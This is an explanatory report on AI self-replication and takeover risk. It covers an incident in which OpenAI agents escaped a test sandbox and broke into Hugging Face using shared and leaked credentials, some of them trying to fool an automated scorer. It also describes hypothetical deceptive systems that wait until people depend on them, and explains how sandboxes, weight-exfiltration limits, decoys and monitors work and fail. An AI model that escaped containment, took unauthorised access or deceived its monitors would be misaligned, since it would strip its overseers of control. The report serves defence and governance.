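A deceptive system might behave well until it had gained enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect deception as well as commit it. They think the main defences against an agent that "escapes" and copies itself are the ones people need against human attackers, such as better cybersecurity and stronger protection for critical infrastructure. AI can help with these too, and they cite Google's use of language models to find flaws in open-source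 software.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face weakens part of this case. Organisations can require a system to prove itself before they grant it access, but OpenAI's agents took access without permission. They gained only data and the ability to run programs, however, and Hugging Face's staff continued to make the company's decisions. The incident is therefore better evidence that AI systems can break into computers than that they can gain authority by doing so.

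Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and would need a separate study. This is a serious gap, because both *AI 2027* and Cotra's scenario end with governments and armed forces depending on AI.

AI Futures Project objects more broadly that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious ones such as hospitals and courts. It cites a study, already available in 2025, in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement, and a survey from the same период in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. It says the users that matter most for a takeover are AI companies, governments and the military, and that little prevents an AI company from using its own latest model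 at once.

The figures show that people consult AI without waiting for their institutions to approve it, but not that they have given up the power to decide. A doctor can still ignore what ChatGPT suggests, though people will check AI advice less often as it becomes more reliable.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and restated the position for more capable systems. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, and they expect that slower change to set the pace of AI's effects.

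Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when a dangerous model is already in circulation. They call resilience, the ability to absorb harm and keep functioning, the most neglected of these defences. For example, a hospital that could treat patients while its computers were down would be harder to threaten. Because resilience has been neglected, it can't yet offer much protection. Kapoor and colleagues also see institutions as an important source of stability, but say they need serious reform.

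In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that no current system should have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They disagree about what would happen later. The three from *AI 2027* expect every safeguard other than alignment to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Much therefore depends on whether companies and governments will follow the advice both sides support even when ignoring it would be profitable.

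### A system that waits until people need it

An AI system might gain control over people without confronting them, by behaving well and being useful until they had handed over so much work that switching it off would cause serious disruption. Competition would push people to hand over this work. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), competitors that do not prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do, which could lead to catastrophe even if the AI systems involved are aligned.

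A takeover could also happen gradually, without beginning with a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a process in which people transfer important decisions to AI, lose the ability to act for themselves, and finally lose any realistic way to reverse the change. The paper adds that delegating work does not by itself lead to this outcome, because people may still have the right to overrule the system, a replacement for it, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

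This argument is strong for a system that people use openly but weak for one hidden on stolen computers, because people can't come to depend on a system they don't know exists. An owner who finds a hidden copy loses nothing by deleting it, and the computer then runs faster. The system could sell its services through a company with human managers, as in a version of Karnofsky's scenario, but it would then have to compete with AI companies that have better models and far more chips.

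Waiting also puts a system at a disadvantage, because its weights do not improve by themselves. A system that escaped in 2026 and waited until 2030 would face defenders using models four years newer. It might replace its own weights with those of a newer open-weight model, but that model would not necessarily have the same aims. The hidden agents in *AI 2027* and Cotra's scenario have to solve the same problem with their successors, but it would be harder for a system that had no influence over how the newer model was trained.

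### The internet route and the company route

The company route avoids several of these difficulties, because AI companies already have the chips, train the new models and have their customers' trust.

| Objection | Spreading over the internet | Spreading inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The machines are scattered and slow | Applies | Does not apply, because the chips are already in data centres |
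| Newer models will overtake the system | Applies | Weaker, because the system may help to train them |
| Nobody has given the system authority | Applies | Weaker as the company and its customers hand over more work |
| Computers need power, parts and repairs | Applies, though owners may supply them unknowingly | Applies, but the company supplies them willingly |
| One owner can switch everything off | Does not apply, because there are thousands of owners | Applies for as long as the company can do without the system |
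| Defenders have AI too | Applies, and they can pay for stronger models | Weaker, because the system may be the company's strongest model |

The internet route completely avoids only the objection that a company could shut the system down, but that objection is important. OpenAI was able to stop its own agents in July 2026, but nobody could have stopped copies on thousands of strangers' machines. A system on the internet would therefore be harder to remove than one inside a company, but less well placed to gain power.

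An AI system that controlled an AI company would still not control a country. A government could cut off the company's electricity, seize its data centres or stop buying its products. Controlling the company would lead to takeover only if governments came to rely on its systems so heavily that they could not do these things, or no longer saw any reason to. This has not happened, and it would involve many decisions that people could make differently.

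Narayanan and Kapoor favour spreading AI among many organisations, partly because they see a danger in concentration. Their example is a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. But they acknowledge that supporting open models would make society more resilient if AI is normal technology, yet might release a superintelligence that nobody could control. Open-weight models affect both routes, because they make people less dependent on any one company and also give a system on the internet something to run.

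### Serious harm without a takeover

A spreading AI system could do great damage without gaining control over people. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the word "existential" for three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is therefore much weaker evidence that it could cause any of these outcomes.

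Persistent crime is probably the easiest of the lesser harms to cause. A network of AI copies that funded itself through fraud would only need to replace the machines it lost. It would not need authority, superhuman intelligence or anyone's trust, and its victims might mistake it for an ordinary criminal gang. Unlike a gang, it could continue after the police had arrested everyone who helped start it.

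Outages could do more damage in a shorter time, and they might happen by accident, as when the Morris worm overloaded computers in 1988. An AI system that took over hospital or utility computers for their processing power could cause similar failures without threatening anyone or intending harm. The owners would then have to find every copy of the system, replace stolen passwords and check whether their data had been altered. They would probably have to keep some services offline while they did this.

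## Which technical measures prevent or reveal such spread?

Technical measures can make it much harder for an AI system to leave its developer's computers, and can help people notice if it does. They work less well once the system is spreading over the internet, because they then depend on thousands of separate computer owners, many of whom install security fixes late or rarely check their machines.

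Nearly all of these measures are ordinary computer security, and they don't have to stop every break-in. In the growth formula, R = a × p × s × L, fixing flaws lowers the chance that an attack succeeds (p), and better detection shortens the time a copy survives (L). If each copy would otherwise produce three more on average, halving both p and L would reduce that number to 0.75, and the spread would die out.

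### Barriers around a test

An AI system that starts in a sandbox has to escape it before it can spread. Developers can run the system in a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a separate computer. They can also limit which addresses that machine may contact, and set separate limits on the network around it. If each of these three barriers failed once in 100 attempts, independently of the others, all three would fail together once in a million attempts.

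A weakness shared by the barriers removes most of this protection. In July 2026, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it through the shared service that supplied software. In its August technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can reach other systems that connect to the internet.

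Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program log in, were another shared weakness. OpenAI had given many test environments the same credential so that agents could download software, and agents later used it as a first step toward gaining administrator rights. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research work and blocked the flaws it knew about, but within days agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

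Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a key leaks. An agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Those credentials would probably have been useless if they had expired within an hour. Short expiry times would have helped in other incidents too. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during tests last summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Expiry dates help much less when an agent controls a machine that is authorized to get new keys.

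### Protecting the weights

An AI system that escapes without its weights still depends on its developer's computers, so the weights need their own protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and some computers will run only software from an approved list.

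Anthropic designed these controls mainly against skilled attackers who do not work for a state. It listed more sophisticated insiders among the threats it still had to address. That gap matters because an AI agent working inside the company, like an insider, already has an account and a reason to be on the network.

One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that stealing them would then take a long time. At 1 MB per second, the 119 GB of the larger Qwen model would take about 33 hours to send. The table shows the time for different limits.

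| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 119 GB | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB per second (a full one-gigabit connection) | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 33 hours | 11.6 days |
| 10 KB per second | 138 days | 3.2 years |

The delay from limiting upload speed is useful only if somebody notices the transfer before it finishes. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July 2026, and the alert that exposed them came on 19 July. At a limit of 1 MB per second, about 950 GB could have left in those eleven days. The limit also has to cover every route out, or the data can leave by an unrestricted one.

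Anthropic therefore combines its limit with monitoring, so that its security systems can block suspicious traffic. In 2025 it called the limit "preliminary" and gave no figure. The company expected eventually to lower it until thieves would find it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. In its full report on the new controls, Anthropic conceded that the first version would almost certainly be imperfect.

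OpenAI has since adopted a similar approach. It says it is restricting outgoing connections from its research computers to approved destinations and checking them for stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* still lists security first among the areas where the company must improve "quickly and dramatically".

A developer serving customers cannot stop all data from leaving its servers, because the model's answers have to get out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that a server send messages only in reply to requests, so that nobody could start a theft from inside alone. It also recommends strong identity checks for people with special access, and a way to withdraw that access quickly. Developers can also check the model's answers for leaked data, but Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid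 detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, conclude that such checks can limit leaks through the answers but not prevent them entirely. A slow leak could be enough to steal a password, though it would be a poor way to steal a huge file of weights.

These measures don't protect weights that are already public, such as those of the Qwen models that copied themselves in the replication experiments, or secret weights that have been stolen. If someone builds an AI worm around an open-weight model, defence begins with the owners of the computers it could spread to.

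### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI's plan to prevent another such incident has four parts:

- **Containment.** OpenAI is putting high-risk tests behind two independent layers of network controls, and it uses its own models to look for weaknesses in them.
- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors read models' reasoning and actions, with the goal of covering all work in which a model can use tools.
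- **Alignment.** Training is to discourage cheating and unauthorised access more consistently, and OpenAI is setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run.
- **Incident response.** New rules settle which alerts staff must pass on, who handles them, and who may stop a test.

The last part deals most directly with what went wrong in June, when staff let a test continue after an alert. Staff who receive a serious alert are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. The pause rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, so it will last only if the monitors are accurate enough for staff to tolerate the interruptions.

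OpenAI says its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But OpenAI is judging its own monitor in hindsight, and the monitor depends on models continuing to reason in words it can follow. Several parts of the plan were also unfinished when OpenAI published it in August.

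### Companies that rent out computers

An escaped AI system would need hardware, which it could try to rent. Hosting companies can check new customers' identities. These checks were among the obstacles models struggled with most in the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 replication tests. A system could avoid them by breaking into machines instead, or a human accomplice could pass them on its behalf.

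Resellers weaken identity checks further. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attackers using AI have lower costs largely because hacking software is widely available and they can combine it with capable open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. An AI company that unknowingly sells to a reseller may know who the reseller is, but not who is using the model. If someone runs an open model on their own hardware, there is no provider to check their identity.

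A host can also monitor how hard its processors are working without reading its customers' data. This should be most useful for finding hijacked machines. If the chips in a retailer's rented server began running at full load day and night, the host could ask the retailer why. Monitoring would be much less useful for finding a paying customer with bad intentions, because people who rent expensive AI chips usually want to keep them busy. None of the replication experiments measured how often a host would notice, so the case for monitoring processor load rests on reasoning alone.

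### Fixes, barriers and decoys

The most basic defence on the wider network is to fix software flaws before an AI system can use them. AI has made this faster. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, large software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

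A fix protects only the machines it is installed on. The NCSC finds that even attackers linked to governments often get in through flaws for which a fix is available but not installed. Owners also have little time to act. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, describes one flaw that attackers used within 24 hours of a demonstration being published, and another that they used within 36 hours.

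On 1 December, the NCSC advised organisations to install fixes within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Connecting fewer systems also helps against previously unknown flaws, like those that OpenAI's agents found, since an AI system can't attack a service it can't reach. Installing fixes in a hurry is risky, because a faulty one can shut down the service it was meant to protect. A hospital may reasonably want to test a fix before installing it on machines that patients depend on.

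Barriers inside a network limit how far an intruder can get from the first machine. Guan and colleagues' worm did not have to get past any. But barriers don't stop an intruder that has credentials for the next part of the network, and at Hugging Face, the agents collected credentials as they moved from one group of machines to the next. The company has since replaced those credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and tightened its rules about what may run on them.

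Decoys can reveal a spreading system. A decoy is a machine, file or password that has no real use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder or has made a mistake. If one machine in 20 on a network is a decoy and a spreading system picks its targets at random, the chance that it touches at least one decoy is 64 per cent after 20 machines (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 92 per cent after 50. A system that could recognise decoys would be less likely to touch one. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research network but hasn't yet reported any results.

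Decoys and alarms are of little use if an intruder can erase the evidence, so defenders try to keep records where the monitored system cannot change them. One way is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. An intruder that took over the first machine could then falsify later entries, but not the existing record of how it got in. OpenAI is applying the same principle by trying to prevent any program from changing the limits on its own network access.

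These logs can't stop an attack, and they help investigators only if the organisation still has them when someone notices a break-in. Keeping them for longer than the usual 90 days is one of the cheaper improvements on this list.

### When AI searches for AI

The language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts revealed the July break-in by connecting several signals. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

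Hugging Face's staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a long log of its actions. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from someone preparing one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The analysis took hours, and the company says such work would usually take days.

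Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack. It says it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial models and has told the providers about the problem. Providers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance for looser filters. Small organisations would still be at a disadvantage, because they may have neither the hardware to run a large model nor the staff to check its conclusions.

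GLM-5.2 is also the open-weight model that completed every step of Anthropic's October experiment on copying AI models to cheap devices. Restricting such models would make an AI worm harder to build, but it would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it used to investigate the attack.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The NCSC has given different answers for the short and the long term on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI was likely to help attackers more for now. Attackers find out at once whether an attack has worked, and automated systems do well when success is that clear. Defenders often can't tell whether a measure has worked. They also act on systems that people are using, where a badly chosen firewall rule can do as much damage as an attack. Chismon concluded that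 a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence down.

The argument about clear feedback applies better to breaking in than to staying hidden. An agent can tell when it has gained control of a machine, but not whether someone elsewhere has read an alert about it. This fits METR's finding that agents were far better at work they could check themselves than at stealth.

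In its annual review, published on 3 November, the NCSC judged that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". They own the systems, so they can add sensors, change how things work and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The NCSC warned that defenders would need investment and discipline to use this advantage. The UK government is putting £70 million into a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the economy, and £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. An earlier pilot found hundreds of possible security problems in the government's own systems, some of them critical.

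At the start of November, officials had still not seen attacks rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The real number of these attacks is probably higher than anyone can prove because, according to Sophos, an attacker's use of AI often leaves no visible trace in monitoring data.

In its November assessment, the NCSC reported that attackers had used no new weaknesses, and it thought that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attackers' AI tools worked quickly and cheaply, but they were noisy and so easy to detect. The NCSC cautioned that future tools might be stealthier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it also expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals very much.

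A week after that assessment, the NCSC updated its advice because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The result weakens one of the main objections to the replication experiments of May 2026, which is that researchers had planted an easy flaw in every target. However, a test environment is still easier to attack than an organisation that watches for intruders and responds to them.

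All of the NCSC's evidence about attacks concerns people who use AI as a tool. An AI system that spread as full copies would probably leave more traces than most of these attackers do. Well-run organisations therefore have a good chance of keeping such a system out or finding it quickly, as long as they can act on what their security tools detect.

However, the system could avoid those organisations and look for machines that nobody maintains. New defences will reach these machines last, because an owner who has not installed last year's fixes is unlikely to install a defensive AI agent. Many owners of the exposed computers that SentinelLABS and others counted could protect them without new technology, by closing them to the internet or requiring a password. Until they do, better security elsewhere will mostly protect hospitals, power grids and AI companies, where an intruder could do the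 most harm or gain the most power.

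## What do company policies and laws require?

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States mostly require developers of the largest models to assess the dangers, publish a safety plan and report certain incidents. They do not forbid building a system that can copy itself. Some companies' policies were once stricter about self-replication, but Anthropic and OpenAI no longer count it among the abilities that require them to add safeguards.

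### How replication lost its place in company policies

The leading AI companies publish safety policies that promise stronger safeguards when an AI system reaches certain levels of ability, called thresholds. One example is being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, treated early signs of self-replication as one of these thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint", which called for more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. The checkpoint also tested for self-replication only indirectly, by measuring whether a model could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, dropped replication from the thresholds.

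*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic's commentary, objected that the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was no longer about containment. The first version was meant to keep a model from escaping and to keep thieves out, while the 2024 version dealt only with security. Its only mention of containment was a bracketed note that autonomous replication might need attention.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page summarising each change to the policy. The page does not mention replication, but it shows that the company was finding thresholds hard to apply. Two weeks before it rewrote the policy as version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that such decisions were becoming more subjective than it would like. It had already promised reports on the risk that its newest models might sabotage its work,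 and version 3.0 requires reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models.

A report of this kind could address replication better than a test of one skill, because the danger also depends on what a model tends to do and what it can reach. But unlike a threshold, a report may describe the problem without committing the company to act. Anthropic can also change its policy at any time. It calls the policy voluntary and has issued eight versions since 2023, four of them this year. An amendment in May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the company's new security standard had to stop, and an AI agent inside the company resembles such an insider.

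OpenAI's first framework tracked "model autonomy", which included replication, as one of its main risk categories. In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication to a list of "research categories", which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as areas that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. To meet them, a harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold for "severe" at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

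The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disliked the change in a blog post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz understood it to mean that OpenAI would worry about replication only if a model also posed some other particular risk. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should track autonomous replication at the top level because the *RepliBench* results, published the same week, showed AI systems getting close to it.

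OpenAI has a point, because a few extra copies of a model do little harm by themselves. But replication could make other harms impossible to undo, which is one of OpenAI's own criteria. OpenAI still tracks hacking ability, so a model that could break into well-defended networks would trigger safeguards. However, a hacking threshold could miss the ability that improved most in the replication experiments, which was getting a large model to run on an unfamiliar machine. Both companies downgraded replication while measured ability at the relevant tasks was rising fast.

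Google DeepMind has changed its approach too. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, the company instead assesses whether a model can reason well enough to undermine human control. That covers a broader danger but is harder to test than whether a model can copy itself and run the copy.

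All these policies come from companies that keep their best models' weights secret. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares eight developers and lists no such policy for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba and Z.ai make open-weight models that copied themselves in experiments this year.

### Calls for a ban

Some scientists want governments to prohibit autonomous replication. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, agreed on "red lines" for AI. The first was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, which is how the system in *AI 2027* gains power.

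The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It asked governments to agree on international red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. The call left the exact list to governments but gave autonomous self-replication as an example.

The Beijing wording would prohibit AI systems from having the ability to copy themselves, even if they never used it. Read literally, it would already rule out the Qwen models that copied themselves in experiments. It might also rule out many ordinary coding agents, because their normal work includes moving files, installing software and starting programs. A ban on the act of unauthorised copying would not affect these agents, but nobody could enforce it until a system had already made a copy. Governments could instead allow companies to build models with this ability only if they first added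 safeguards. This would write into law the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI abandoned.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Developers can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

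The European code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication as one possible source of the risk. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess before releasing a model. Signatories therefore have to consider replication even if their own policies have no threshold for it.

The code also treats an AI model as a possible insider threat. Signatories must use sandboxes to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration. They must keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, and set up alerts for any attempt to copy the weights to a device they do not manage.

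If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

Self-exfiltration falls under the five-day rule. The definition includes a model gaining access to its weights in secure storage, as well as moving them. Reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report.

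However, the five-day deadline starts on the day the company learns that its model was involved. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Under this rule, it could have reported as late as two weeks after the break-in. An AI system that could hide from its developer would delay the report for as long as it stayed hidden.

Companies also do not have to report losing control of a model unless it leads to one of these harms. The code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Companies have to mention patterns of near misses only when they report a related serious incident.

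OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in the spring. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* confirms that the European Commission received a report from OpenAI, but a spokesperson would not say when. The agents had stolen nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the EU AI Act's fixed deadlines clearly applied. That left the Act's general duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

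### Does European law cover a test?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Anselm Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the July break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules, because it happened during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Küsters calls this gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation avoids this gap because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

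However, the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test (MLex, 2026). OpenAI never meant to test its agents on a real company, so the exemption covers the break-in if intention decides the matter, but it may not if the effects do.

OpenAI's position is weaker for the few agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, because the company was already selling that model. The exemption may not protect companies that use an unreleased model internally, either. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act applies once a company puts a system containing the model into service, even if only its own staff use it. A separate exemption covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. On this reading, the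 Act would cover an agent that wrote a company's everyday software, which matters for scenarios in which a system gains power inside the company that developed it.

The European Commission may soon have to take a position. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. On 9 October, the Commission's expert advisers held a special meeting on incidents involving loss of control, according to its *AI scientific panel* page. By then, the AI Office had begun sending formal requests for information to leading developers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found them insufficient. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor use, and security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out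 of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that they could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission will only confirm that it is assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument does not depend on whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, but a company could still reply that the Act exempts the research.

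The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine companies for supplying incomplete information or refusing to take corrective measures, so they have a reason to cooperate even while they dispute whether the Act applies.

### What three American states require

In California, developers of the largest models have had to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) list loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk, but the reporting rule is much narrower. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than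 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The remaining category applies even if no harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but excludes tests designed to provoke this behaviour. This is the part of the law most relevant to a system that spreads in secret, though it depends on the developer noticing the deception.

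Nobody was hurt in the July incident, so it would probably have been reportable only under that last category. Lawyers could argue about whether the automated scorer that some agents tried to fool counted as monitoring, and whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI system could therefore copy itself to thousands of computers without clearly requiring a report in California, as long as it injured nobody and did not deceive its developer.

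New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses much the same definitions but requires faster reports. The deadlines and the treatment of testing compare as follows:

| Rules | When self-exfiltration is reportable | Usual deadline | Internal tests and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | When a model gains access to its stored weights | Five days | Tests before release disputed; internal use arguably covered |
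| California's SB 53 | When it causes death or injury | 15 days | Developers regularly report risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | When it causes death or injury | 72 hours | Incident reports must mention internal use |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets the state make further rules. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* notes that members of the public will be able to report incidents too. Public reports could help in cases like the German wiki, which outsiders discovered.

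California deals more directly with what happens inside companies. Every three months, large developers must send the state's emergency office an assessment of catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. They must also publish their safety policies and announce any change within 30 days, and they may not lie about whether they are following them. These rules give voluntary policies some legal force, but companies still decide most of what goes into them. A developer can remove replication from its thresholds as long as it publishes the change.

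The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An auditor might find that a company had ignored alerts or failed to protect its model weights. Because the audits are a year apart, though, the law is better suited to checking whether a company has good procedures than to catching a system that is spreading.

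These state laws may not last in their present form. The legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single set of federal rules.

### What the rules leave out

The laws are weakest for small models, which could spread over the internet most easily. They apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York start at 10²⁶. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. A model with 27 billion parameters would therefore reach the EU's threshold after about 62 trillion tokens, and the states' threshold after about 620 trillion.

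Alibaba reported training its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used a similar amount for Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself from Canada to India, that model falls below both figures. The Commission can apply the stricter rules to a smaller model if it decides the model is dangerous enough.

Even for larger open-weight models, these rules apply mainly to what the developer does before release. The code's measures for protecting weights cover only weights that have not been released. A person who put an open-weight model into a worm would break ordinary computer-crime laws, like the US law used to convict Robert Morris in 1990. Those laws may deter people, but they would not deter an AI system that spread by itself.

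These rules are aimed at AI developers and place few duties on hosting companies. Neither the EU code nor the state laws require a company that rents out chips to check whether a customer is secretly acting for an AI system, or to look for unauthorised copies of a model. Some hosts check their customers anyway, but an AI system looking for hardware could try those that don't.

The rules also provide no way to remove copies in other countries. Of the three countries that Qwen3.6-27B's copies reached, only Finland is in the EU. The Commission could fine the developer or restrict the model's sale in Europe, but it cannot make the owner of a server in India delete a copy. Under New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, officials in one state would at least learn of the incident, but they would then have to find someone abroad with the authority to act.

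## What could be done after a system had already spread?

Once an AI system had copied itself to many machines, switching off one machine would stop only the copy running on it. People would have to find the other working copies, some of them abroad, and deal with saved weights that could be used to restart the system later. Police and companies have done similar work against botnets, with mixed results. No one has a proven way to do it worldwide against a capable AI system.

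### Why removal is hard to finish

Suppose that a system has 1,000 copies and that defenders have the same independent chance of finding and removing each one.

| Chance of finding each copy | Average number missed | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 10 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a system has made about 1,000 copies of itself, a search that finds 99 per cent of them still leaves about ten. Whether those ten start the spread again depends on R, the average number of new copies that each copy produces. If R is still 1.5, they are almost certain to. If defenders have brought R down to 0.9, the ten will lead to about 90 more copies before the spread dies out. Fixing vulnerable machines, which lowers R, can therefore matter more than finding the last copy.

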